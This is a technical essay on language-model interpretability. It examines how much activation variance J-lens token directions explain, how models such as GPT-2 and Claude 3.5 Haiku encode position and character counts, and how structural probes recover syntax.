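The 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. In a related experiment, the model read comma-separated lists of 80 words. After only the word "shark", the lens's top 25 already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the words on a list were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked in the top 25 at any comma, counting each word by its best rank across all the workspace layers. At a single layer, only one or two did. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category ranked in the top 25 after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet.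 Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses invited by Anthropic, that the method inflates the figure of 25 because it extracts output tokens, several of which may describe one object or scene.

### The share that 25 vectors explain

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed the explained share of variance at five workspace layers, using each layer's median occupancy as the budget, and subtracted the share explained by the random control. The difference did not exceed 10% at any of the five layers.

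The subtraction matters because gradient pursuit selects directions that fit the vector, and even random directions explain more of it when selected this way. In $d$ dimensions, a direction chosen without regard to the vector explains on average $1/d$ of its squared length, so 25 such directions explain about 0.9% in GPT-OSS-120B's 2,880-dimensional residual stream. Suppose we instead draw one random direction for each of that model's 201,088 tokens and pick the 25 that best match a given vector. If we treat the inner products as normally distributed, these 25 explain about 12% of its squared length. With 8,192 dimensions and the same number of tokens, they explain about 4.5%.

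The phrase "same-size random control set" could describe either procedure, but the occupancy rule points to the second. Against blindly chosen directions, even a meaningless dictionary of 200,000 vectors would keep winning for hundreds of steps, so the count would not stop at 25. If the control did pick its best matches, the J-lens vectors explain up to 10% plus whatever the control explains. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the total is hard to guess, but 15% or 20% would not be surprising. (Real activations and real J-lens vectors both favour some directions over others, so the numbers for random ones are only a guide.)

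Restatements of the result tend to omit the control. For example, the methods section of the J-lens paper reports that the J-space component accounts for no more than 10% of total activation variance, and Dehaene and colleagues likewise give less than 10% in any layer. The claim that "over 90% lies outside" is therefore somewhat stronger than the measurement supports, although most of the variance lies outside with or without the control.

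So far the figure also comes only from one laboratory's analysis of its own model. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to the same commentary, accepts the paper's central claim but isn't convinced of all the finer details in the part with the capacity measurements. He thinks some of those details may not generalize between models. His team's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B covers verbal reports, the similarity of J-lens vectors across layers, the effect of instructions on the lens, and the recovery of intermediate concepts, but not occupancy or explained variance.

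### Vectors built for a single concept

An activation carries everything the model needs at a position, so we might expect any one kind of content to make up a small share of it. A vector built to represent one nameable concept is a harder test. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built such vectors by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recording the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. With a budget of $k = 16$, the J-space component carries a median of only 6–7% of the variance of these vectors, across concepts and workspace layers. This puts a concept vector about 75° from its J-space component and about 15° from its remainder.

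They also built probes for the bridge entities of two-hop questions. Each probe is the average activation over prompts that imply the same entity through different clues and ask different things about it, minus the average over all the entities. With $k = 25$, the J-space component typically explains about 10–15% of a probe's variance. The difference from the concept vectors is probably due in part to the larger $k$, and may also be due in part to averaging over varied prompts, which cancels content specific to any single prompt.

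Neither of these figures has a random control, unlike the figure for whole activations. In the calculation with random directions, the 16 best matches explain about 8% of an arbitrary vector at a width of 2,880 and about 3% at 8,192. The size of the J-space component therefore doesn't show that concept vectors favour token directions. Swapping the J-space component and the remainder separately gives better evidence, because the J-space component has the larger effect on the model's answers despite being smaller.

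A word's token vector can account for a small share of a residual-stream vector and still produce a very clear readout. Suppose 6% of a vector's squared length lies along the token vector for "spider" and the rest points in random directions. With 2,880 dimensions, the score for "spider" is then about 13 standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 201,088 random scores would be only about 4.5 above it. "Spider" ranks first by a wide margin, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much of the vector it accounts for.

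### Why the span covers everything and a sparse code covers little

In the layers where all these shares are so small, the J-lens vectors point in widely varied directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among these vectors. The fraction rises sharply about a third of the way through the model, where the vectors spread over most of the dimensions. It rises again near the end, as $J_\ell$ approaches the identity matrix and the lens takes on the full dimensionality of $W_U$.

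This measures only the dictionary and doesn't involve activations. A dictionary can span the whole space and still offer no good short description of a particular vector. With 201,088 random directions in 2,880 dimensions, the one nearest to any vector we choose is typically about 85° away, which is close to perpendicular. With the same number in three dimensions, the nearest would almost certainly be within a degree.

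In the same random setting, about 240 well-chosen directions explain half of a vector's squared length, and any 2,880 independent directions explain all of it if coefficients can be negative. So for the same activation and the same token vectors, the share left outside can range from most of the activation when the fit uses 25 directions to almost none when it uses thousands.

Superposition could plausibly explain why real activations behave this way. The J-lens paper treats the J-lens vectors as a subset of the model's feature directions, one for each token. Suppose 400 features are active at some position, equally strong and nearly perpendicular, and 25 of them coincide with token vectors. Those 25 account for $25/400$, or about 6%, of the squared length. The other 375 still affect the logits, but each contributes only a little to each of thousands of tokens, so none would show up in a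 list of 25 tokens.

The numbers in that example are invented, and other arrangements would give the same 6%, such as one very strong direction with no token of its own. To tell whether there are many unnamed features or a few strong ones, we need to count them.

### Counting features instead of variance

SAEs split activations into separate directions, which makes it possible to count them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed the lens-kurtosis of each feature's direction and checked whether it exceeded a baseline. The fraction of features above the baseline starts to rise where the workspace layers begin and peaks at about 15% of the dictionary.

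That 15% excludes "motor" features. A feature counts as motor if the actual next token is among its ten highest-scoring lens tokens more than 10% of the time on the texts where it is most active. The 10% threshold is arbitrary. The rule removes only features that predict a particular next word. For example, it would exclude a feature that fires just before the model writes "limit", but it keeps the feature for numeric limits, which fires on phrases such as "strictly positive".

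The kurtosis cutoff is less clear, because the paper gives no numerical threshold. For layer 50, with a dictionary of a million features, it compares the distribution of kurtosis with that of random directions with matched covariance, which presumably supplies the baseline. Most features have low kurtosis and a few have very high values, so a stricter or looser cutoff could change the count considerably. The roughly 85% that remain are therefore not all equally unrelated to the vocabulary. Those with the lowest kurtosis are mostly syntactic and bookkeeping features, but many others presumably lie in between.

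The share of features also doesn't measure the share of variance, because features differ in how often and how strongly they activate. The paper reweights the count in two ways. L0 weights each feature by how often it is active, and L1 weights it by its total activation. J-space features activate more strongly than average but less often, at least in the second half of the workspace layers.

If 15% of features are aligned with the J-space, they could account for almost any share of variance, because that share also depends on how often and how strongly features fire. In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 features, 150 are aligned. Each aligned feature fires on one token in 2,000 with strength 4, and every other feature fires on one token in 1,000 with strength 2. The aligned features then account for only 8% of all firings. Weighted by strength, their share is 15%. Weighted by squared strength,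 which is closest to variance if the directions are perpendicular, it is 26%. The actual shares in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be quite different.

The count also depends on the SAE. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues caution that SAE features may not match the model's own divisions between representations, and that one feature may combine content from inside and outside the J-space. If an SAE represents one concept with twenty narrow features, that concept counts twenty times.

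### A decomposition anchored to the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from a single token, the one that the model currently predicts. The study covers eighteen models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It includes base and instruction-tuned versions. Each activation becomes a sum of four components:

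$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F.$$

The first, $h_P$ ("predictive"), is the projection of $h$ onto $\hat u$, the normalized $W_U$ row of the model's final predicted token, so $h_P = \hat u\,(\hat u^\top h)$. Guda uses the same $\hat u$ at every layer so that differences between layers reflect changes in the activations. A direction taken from each layer's own logit lens would change along with the activations.

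The other three come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Guda subtracts $h_P$ from the activations of many prompts, finds the leading directions of what is left, and projects each activation onto them to get $h_D$ ("discriminative"). Repeating this on the remainder gives $h_S$ ("situational"). The rest is $h_F$ ("framework"), which spans thousands of dimensions. All prompts share the same D and S directions, but $\hat u$ can differ between prompts because they may predict different tokens.

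The number of directions in D and S comes from the participation ratio of the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ directions have equal variance and all others have none, the ratio is $m$. For three directions with variances 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5. Guda rounds the ratio and limits it to between 2 and 12.

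P, D and S together form what Guda calls the prediction interface. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the interface has fewer than 20 effective dimensions. This number doesn't grow with the width of the model, so F takes up all the additional width. For GPT-OSS-120B, 20 dimensions would be 0.7% of the residual stream. But D and S consist of directions chosen for their high variance, so their share of the variance is necessarily larger than their share of the dimensions.

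Some of this narrowness may come from the method. With D and S each limited to 12, the three parts can have at most 25 dimensions in total, whatever the model's width, so evidence for a constant size has to come from the participation ratios before the limit applies. Those ratios also depend on the prompts. Prompts that differ in only a few respects will produce variance in only a few directions, and Guda accepts that the effective dimensionality depends on how much the prompts require the model to distinguish. On the same prompts, the effective dimensionality stays about the same across models of different widths, which is more informative than its value.

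Only P is determined by $W_U$, so the "interface" is also less closely connected to the vocabulary than its name suggests. Guda reports that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. Removing it therefore barely changes those axes, and D must be close to what ordinary PCA would find without reference to tokens. We would expect an arbitrary direction to be nearly perpendicular to them too, because in 2,880 dimensions, ten fixed axes capture on average only 0.35% of a random direction's squared length. D may well strongly influence the next token, but its definition doesn't make it a vocabulary direction, and P + D + S is not another estimate of the J-space.

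Guda concludes that most residual-stream variance is only weakly visible to the readout. This agrees in direction with the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and extends it to open models, but the two studies draw the boundary so differently that the numbers from one can't be used to check those from the other.

### What a share of variance leaves open

A mean that all activations share can make a readout look much worse than it is. Suppose activations have an average squared length of 100, of which 90 comes from the shared mean. If token vectors explain 6 of the remaining 10 units and none of the mean, the J-space share is 6% before the mean is subtracted and 60% after. In Guda's decomposition, most of this mean would be in F. PCA centres the data to find its directions, but the projections use the original activations, so F can be very long without varying much. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the concept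 vectors and bridge probes help to rule out a shared mean as the explanation, because both have an average subtracted and still lie mostly outside the J-space.

A few coordinates with very large variance can have a similar effect. Earlier work that Guda cites found coordinate axes whose statistics differ systematically from the rest. Suppose one coordinate has variance 900 and a hundred others have variance 1 each, and token vectors explain half the variance of the hundred and none of the large one. Token vectors then explain 5% of the total variance. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every principal direction has the same variance, raises this to almost 50%, because the large coordinate now counts as only one of 101. Whitening isn't more correct in general, since it also enlarges directions that may contain only noise, but it makes percentages from different studies hard to compare.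 For example, the oracle lens, one of the methods that describe activations in phrases, explains 31% of whitened variance in Claude Haiku 4.5, which can't be compared directly with the 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even with these adjustments, variance does not measure information. If a model wrote its line count along the same direction at a tenth of the strength, the count would contribute a hundredth as much variance. A probe with weights ten times as large would still recover it equally well, as long as noise and other features didn't obscure it. A constant vector, however long, carries no information about the text.

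A component's share of the variance also doesn't measure how much later layers depend on it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared how strongly the next MLP block responds to unit vectors in different directions. In the workspace layers, its output for J-lens vectors rises to roughly ten times its output for random directions, so a small component could dominate what the block computes. If the block were linear and treated the remainder of a concept vector like a random direction, a J-space component with 6% of the variance would produce about 86% of the squared length of the output. The block isn't linear, and a real remainder may get a stronger response than a random direction would, so the true figure could be much lower.

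Directions that vary little or lie far from any token can still affect generation. Of Guda's four components, F has the least variance per dimension, and it aligns only weakly with the next token. Yet when Guda intervened on F, generation depended on it at every step, and its direction mattered more than its length.

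## Decoding position and character counts

To find out what the variance outside the token directions encodes, researchers need a variable whose value they know at every token. Position is the simplest such variable. A script can compute each token's place in the text and, if the text is wrapped, its place on the line.

### How position enters a transformer

An attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions. If the weights depended only on the tokens, the first layer would add the same vector to "today" in "the dog saw the man today" and "the man saw the dog today". Transformers get information about order in several ways, and each leaves something different in the residual stream.

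GPT-2 has a learned table $W_{\text{pos}}$ with one row for each position, and the residual stream at position $t$ begins as the token's embedding plus row $t$. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) measures what remains of this row after the first MLP block by running the block with and without the row and subtracting the results. One vector per position approximates the difference well across tokens, with a median cosine similarity above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first, so the block does not thoroughly mix position with token content.

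Llama 2 and Gemma 2 use rotary encoding, which acts only inside attention. The head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. If $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by $\phi$ and $\theta$ is the angle per position, the score between a query $q$ at position $t$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ is

$$\big(R(t\theta)\,q\big)^{\!\top} \big(R(j\theta)\,k\big) = q^\top R\big((j-t)\theta\big)\,k.$$

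The attention scores depend on position only through the distance $j - t$. The head doesn't rotate the vectors it adds to the residual stream, so position can affect them only through the attention weights.

The causal mask, which lets position $t$ attend only to positions up to $t$, is another source of position information. Suppose every text opens with the same marker, a head spreads its attention evenly, and the marker contributes a vector $u$. At position $t$, the head writes $u/t$ plus an average over the other tokens. Position 10 receives a tenth of $u$ and position 100 a hundredth, so a later block can read the position from the amount of $u$. Without the mask, every position in a text of $T$ tokens would receive $u/T$. The first layer of a rotary model can therefore write position into the residual stream.

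### Averaging away everything except position

To see what a model does write, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, average over many texts. They split the residual stream of text $c$ at position $t$ in a given layer into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$ minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 1 and 3 at the two positions of one text, and 5 and 9 in another. Then $\mu$ is 4.5, the positional parts are −1.5 and 1.5, and the context parts are −2.5 and 2.5. The remainders are all 0.5 or −0.5, because the coordinate rises more in the second text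 than in the first.

With 6,400 texts, the vectors $\text{pos}_1, \text{pos}_2, \dots$ trace a smooth curve in GPT-2, often a spiral. Song and Zhong estimate the curve's rank at about 11, averaged over layers, although even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. Three low frequencies account for 95% of the pattern of similarities between positions. The low rank follows from the smoothness. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarity between two positional vectors changes smoothly with both positions, a few slow cosine waves approximate the matrix of similarities, and the error shrinks quickly as more waves are added.

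The average length of GPT-2's activations grows more than a hundredfold across the layers, and the activations at layers 0 and 1 are nearly perpendicular. The layers therefore seem to rebuild the curve, although residual connections could in principle carry it forward unchanged from the embedding table. In the last few layers, the curve may collapse into fewer dimensions. Song and Zhong suggest that the model may have finished using context by then, or that the collapse may be an artefact of optimization.

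The positional part is much smaller in models that don't add position at the start. Song and Zhong compare its largest singular value with that of the centred activations. The ratio is 0.76 or 0.84 in GPT-2, depending on the dataset, about 0.3 in BLOOM, which penalizes distance inside attention, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2. These are ratios of lengths along the strongest directions, not shares of variance. Llama 2's curve still has an estimated rank of about 9, and because the model adds no position at the start, its layers must have computed the curve. We can't tell from the averages whether the layers used the mask, the rotary distances or both.

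Position is also less separate from topic in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between positional and context vectors is between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, compared with about 0.05 or less in GPT-2.

Song and Zhong examine how attention uses the curve. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the attention score peaks at the token's own position for more than 80% of positions. Because the curve is smooth, neighbouring positions also score highly, which would explain why so many heads attend locally. A variable used this way favours no particular word, since its effect depends on which words are nearby, and such effects tend to cancel in an average Jacobian.

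The decomposition captures only the effects of absolute position that are consistent across texts. In ordinary documents, the 57th token can fall anywhere on a line, so the character count within the line mostly averages out of $\text{pos}_{57}$ and ends up in the leftover term. An average alone also can't show that later layers depend on the curve.

### A second copy of position in GPT-2

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, come to position from a different direction. They first predict what an attention head would write if it knew which tokens were in the context but not their order. Let $W_{st}$ be the average attention that a token of type $s$ gives to type $t$ when $t$ is present, and let $\mu_t$ now stand for the average vector that the head moves from tokens of type $t$. If each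 type occurs only once in a context $X$, the prediction is

$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat A_{st}\,\mu_t, \qquad \hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}.$$

They call this a mean field. Shuffling the context does not change it, so a head that differs from it must be using token order or some other feature of the particular text.

Position became useful only after the early stage of training. Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every head in three Pythia models with this prediction for the thousand most frequent token types. Up to about the hundredth training step, the substitution barely changed the loss, even though the loss had already fallen by more than three nats (natural-log units).

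In the fully trained GPT-2 small, five of the twenty heads that depart furthest from the mean field carry position. Four are in layer 1 and one is in layer 2, counting from zero. For each head, Adler and colleagues subtract its average output for the current token's type and study the remaining variance. A linear function of the current position's row in $W_{\text{pos}}$ explains 61% to 67% of it. A fit to smooth functions of position explains 90% to 99%, so how purely positional the heads are depends on the measure. Two directions contain 97–98% of the positional part of each head's output. As position increases, the coefficient on the first direction moves steadily from one sign to the other, while the coefficient on the second traces an arc.

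Three of the five heads work much like the evenly spread head above, except that their weights are learned. They attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the amount of attention depends almost entirely on the current position. A linear function of that position's row in $W_{\text{pos}}$ predicts the amount with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.996. Each head adds the same vector from the marker every time, scaled by its attention to the marker.

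GPT-2's residual stream already contains position, and these heads write a second copy, about as large as the first or larger, in mostly new directions. They don't appear to simply amplify the original. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the variance of the original positional vectors, but only between 0.2% and 19% of each head's positional output lies in them.

To test whether later layers use this copy, Adler and colleagues found a 20-dimensional subspace that holds 88% of the heads' combined positional output and removed it from those five heads only, leaving the original vectors from $W_{\text{pos}}$ in place. Next-token loss rose by 0.0117 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1.2%. The rise was 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers and close to zero for punctuation. Attention patterns changed most in layer 2, so the heads there probably use the copy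 most.

The effect is 38 times as large as one control and about 11 times as large as the other, although the paper describes it as 38 times the controls. The first control, removing the same subspace from layer-1 heads that don't write position into it, raised the loss by 0.0003 nats. The second, removing a random 20-dimensional subspace from the five heads, raised it by 0.0011 nats. Both controls are fairly weak, so the size of the ratios is not very impressive. The first removes little because those heads put little in the subspace, and the second removes little because a random 20 of 768 dimensions holds on average under 3% of a vector's squared length. A better control would remove an equally large non-positional part of the same five heads' output. The result still supports the claim that later layers use the second copy.

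Deleting random subspaces can damage a small model too much to serve as a control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) deletes two-dimensional subspaces and measures how much models still benefit when a block of random tokens repeats. In GPT-Neo-125M, random deletions destroy 60–98% of the benefit, so the paper excludes that model from the comparison.

Adler and colleagues found no comparable group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to rotary encoding, which keeps absolute position out of the vectors that heads move. The second copy may therefore be specific to GPT-2's design. Rotary models also have to count characters, though, because no positional encoding gives the number of characters on a line.

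### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee and colleagues applied the averaging idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, this time labeling each token with the number of characters since the last line break. They removed the line breaks from a corpus of prose, rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

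Their first attempt, with probes and patching alone, made little progress. They didn't yet know to distinguish the count from the line width, didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and started with linear regressions, which fit a single direction. Such a regression predicts the count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the count is stored along one direction, because a curve can also rise steadily along one direction. The researchers found the curve through a family of ten features from a sparse dictionary, a relative of the SAE. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap and grow wider at higher counts. The model's estimate is also somewhat imprecise. Probes with one output for each possible count are typically off by about 5 characters.

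A curve in six dimensions lets the model represent 150 counts with vectors that have similar lengths but point in different directions. Giving each count its own direction would require 150 dimensions. If all the counts shared a single direction, either the largest would need very long vectors or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Normalization makes this worse because it removes differences in length.

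The model builds the curve from token lengths, which are already encoded in the embedding matrix. Five heads in layer 0 do most of the initial computation. Each attends only to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then gradually shifts its attention to the tokens on the line. The attention remaining on the line break therefore indicates how far along the line the model is, just as attention to the start of the text indicates position in GPT-2. For example, a hypothetical head might attend only to the line break for 5 tokens and not at all after 15. An average token has about 4 characters, so full attention to the break should push the estimate towards 20 characters and no attention should push it towards 60. The head then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

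Each layer-0 head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but the outputs change at different points, so their sum curves. The estimate has an $R^2$ of 0.93 with these five heads and 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

### Comparing the count with the line width

One of the test prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and stops at "called", 42 characters into a line. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, would need ten more characters including the space, so the model should break the line.

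It stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a curve similar to the one for the count. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two. A circle illustrates how. Place a count $i$ at angle $2i$ degrees and a width $k$ at angle $2k$ degrees. If a head rotates the count forward by 8 characters, or 16 degrees, the inner product of the two unit vectors is

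$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big).$$

For a width of 50, this product is largest at a count of 42, so the head attends most strongly to the earlier line break when 8 characters remain. The same match would work equally well for a width of 80 and a count of 72. The algebra is the same as in rotary encoding, except that the angle reflects the count instead of the token's position in the text. If the count and the width both lay on a straight line, their product would grow with either one and have no peak where they match.

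The peak is broad on the circle. A count of 20 still gives 0.72, compared with 1 for a count of 42. The additional dimensions of the real curve narrow the peak, and the model also combines several boundary heads with different offsets. One head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads separates them. The result is a new variable, the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

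At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two vectors preserves both numbers, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary in three dimensions ranks a position that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time. A late feature that activates when the next word won't fit then raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". The calculation up to this point uses lengths and differences without needing the name of any number.

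Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. Removing its subspace from one early layer hurts predictions substantially only where the next token is a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average vector for the true count with that for another count $c$,

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_c,$$

at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt and in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

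The researchers could also disrupt the counting heads by editing the text. In the output of tools that compare versions of code, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. When they inserted it into the prompt without changing the line length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones looked mostly like code or delimiters.

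Later work suggests that this isn't unique to one model. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trains a small transformer on line breaks at a fixed width. Removing the count subspace has no effect early in training, but it increasingly hurts performance as the curve forms. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds SAE features in open models that respond most strongly near particular positions in the line. The automatically generated labels for such features often leave out their role in counting, so even a method that finds the variable without a vocabulary readout can fail to identify what it represents.

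### When the count becomes a numeral

The numbers up to 150 all have names, and a model can write them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore tests whether the character count appears as a numeral in the J-lens of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, if so, whether that matters. The researchers gave the model eleven short wrapped passages and asked it to continue the passage, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number's name. It did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

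Two-digit numerals and number words almost never appeared among the top three J-lens tokens while the model continued the text, but they did appear when it had to state the count. In one passage, they appeared at twenty positions, and the model answered "46". They appeared at even more positions when the model had to give the first letter, although its answer, "F", contained no number.

The researchers then swapped each numeral in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, at every position. The stated count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the model wrapped the text at the same place as before. Across the eleven passages, the answers to the two questions reliably followed the swap and the line breaks did not. (An exact substitution would give 66. The answer may be one off because several neighbouring numerals are active at once. In a related test,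 the lens at the end of a 40-character line showed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43.)

The task has a similar effect on whether the lens names a passage's tense or the part of speech of its next word. For the count, however, the unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it may seem. A swap exchanges two coordinates, so for 46 and 66 it adds

$$(c_{66} - c_{46})\,(v_{46} - v_{66})$$

to the vector. If neither numeral is active, the two coordinates are probably close to equal and the swap changes almost nothing. The test does rule out a numeral component that is too weak to reach the top three but still controls the line break. It doesn't change the count that the model actually uses for wrapping, so it can't show where that count is.

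The evidence for where the count is stored comes from the earlier study, in which editing the curve did move the line break, but that study used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. If Sonnet 4.5 works the same way, the search with the J-lens may also be for the wrong number. In 3.5 Haiku, the early layers compute the count, and the boundary heads convert it into the number of characters remaining. The J-lens's output becomes readable only about a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5. By then, the number that matters for a line of 46 characters with a limit of 50 could be 4, and a search for two-digit numerals would miss the digit "4", though not the word "four".

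Despite these reservations, the results are consistent with each other. The lens likely shows no numbers during ordinary wrapping because the working copy of the count is in a format suited to comparing lengths, which later blocks can read without making any numeral more probable. A missing word can't be the reason, since the vocabulary has a token for the count and the same model can produce it when asked.

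It is less clear how the model produces the numeral when someone asks for the count. It might translate the working copy into a numeral, or it might count the line again by another route. Editing the curve in Sonnet 4.5 while the model answers would help to tell these apart. If the stated count changed with the curve, that would suggest the numeral comes from the working copy.

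## Decoding syntax and bookkeeping

The grammatical structure of a sentence consists of relations between words, so it has no token of its own, unlike a character count of 46. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the verb is plural because of "keys", even though "cabinet" is right next to it. A model that reliably gets such verbs right needs some way to connect them to their subjects. Researchers looked for this structure in language models years before the J-lens existed, and the objections to their probes apply to probes for any variable without its own token.

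### Parse trees as distances

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on. In the example, "keys" depends on "rattle" and "cabinet" depends on "keys". The links form a tree, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" is one link from "rattle", and "cabinet" is two. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances and the tree determine each other if we ignore the direction of the links. A probe that recovers every distance therefore recovers the shape of the tree.

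Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a single matrix $B$ that works for every sentence, such that

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|_2^2 \approx \text{the syntactic distance between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

They found one for ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, but not for the baseline representations. With a similar map, the squared length $\|Bh\|_2^2$ represents a word's depth in the tree, which is the number of links between the word and the top.

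The squares matter because ordinary distances can't reproduce every tree. If a word has three dependents, it is one link from each of them, and each pair of dependents is two links apart. The word would have to lie halfway between the members of every pair, which is impossible for three different points. Squared distances work if each link is one step along a new perpendicular axis. With "rattle" at the origin, "keys" is at $(1, 0)$ and "cabinet" is at $(1, 1)$, so their squared distances from "rattle" are 1 and 2, which match the number of links.

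A lens has no natural way to show distance or depth. It takes one vector at a time, and a distance depends on two. Depth depends on one vector, but it corresponds to the length of $Bh$, which is the same as the length of $-Bh$. Any linear score gives $Bh$ and $-Bh$ opposite signs, so two words at the same depth could have opposite effects on the same tokens.

Distances also leave out part of the grammar. In "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", both nouns are one link from the verb and two links from each other, so the distances don't show which noun is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the structural probe's distances can show whether two words are linked, but not the link's type or direction. It proposes polar coordinates, which add an angle to the distance.

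### Whether the probe does the parsing

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) argues that a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary parser mainly in what the researcher intends to do with it. Both learn from human-annotated sentences, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned from the annotations. For instance, a probe could learn that "dog" and "bark" usually go together, even if the model's vectors encode only the words and not how they connect. The paper's experiments are named after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's poem of nonsense words in grammatical sentences. A probe that relied on word meanings should do worse on such sentences.

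The training objective also affects the score. The same paper describes a second probe with the same parameters as Hewitt and Manning's, but trained to predict the correct tree instead of the correct distances. Any difference between their scores can't come from the model, because both probes use the same vectors.

A control task measures how much a probe can learn without help from the model. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence, and trains the probe to predict it. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only succeed by memorizing words. If a probe reaches 97% on real parts of speech and 95% on random tags, its high score on parts of speech means little, because it could have memorized those too. A smaller probe that reaches 94% on parts of speech and 60% on random tags would give much better evidence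 that the vectors encode parts of speech, despite its lower score on the real task.

To find out whether the model also uses the information, researchers can remove it. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the space spanned by the rows of $B$ the syntactic subspace. Subtracting a vector's component in this subspace gives

$$h' = h - B^\dagger B h, \qquad Bh' = 0,$$

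so every distance that the probe predicts becomes zero. If the model then starts to write "the keys to the cabinet rattles", it was using something in the subspace. As with GPT-2's second copy of position, the removal needs a control of equal size. The subspace may also contain other information, so the evidence is better if agreement errors rise much more than errors of other kinds.

Researchers still use the structural probe on newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a $B$ with 64 rows at each layer of large language models, using annotated English text. It then compares the distance between corresponding words in different constructions, such as infinitival and bare ones. A difference that the annotations don't predict would be evidence of structure missing from the annotations. *Derivational Probing* (2025) follows how syntactic structure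 builds up over the layers. Its measure, the expected layer, is the average layer number weighted by how much the probe's score improves at each layer. If the score rises from 50% to 60% at the first layer and to 80% at the second, and then stays the same, the expected layer is about 1.7. Both methods show where syntax can be decoded, but the model may not use it there.

### Using a property without naming it

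A model that continues a story in the past tense has to keep track of the tense, but it doesn't need the word "past". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the word appears in the J-lens anyway. In its paired-question experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the same short passage after a question asking for either the next word or a property of the text, such as its tense. The researchers apply the J-lens at every token of the passage and record where the property's name ranks among the top ten.

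One passage leads up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answers "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appears in the lens. When asked for that word's part of speech, the model answers "adjective", and related tokens appear in the lens at three positions in the passage. In another passage, "past" appears in the lens only when the model is asked when the events took place.

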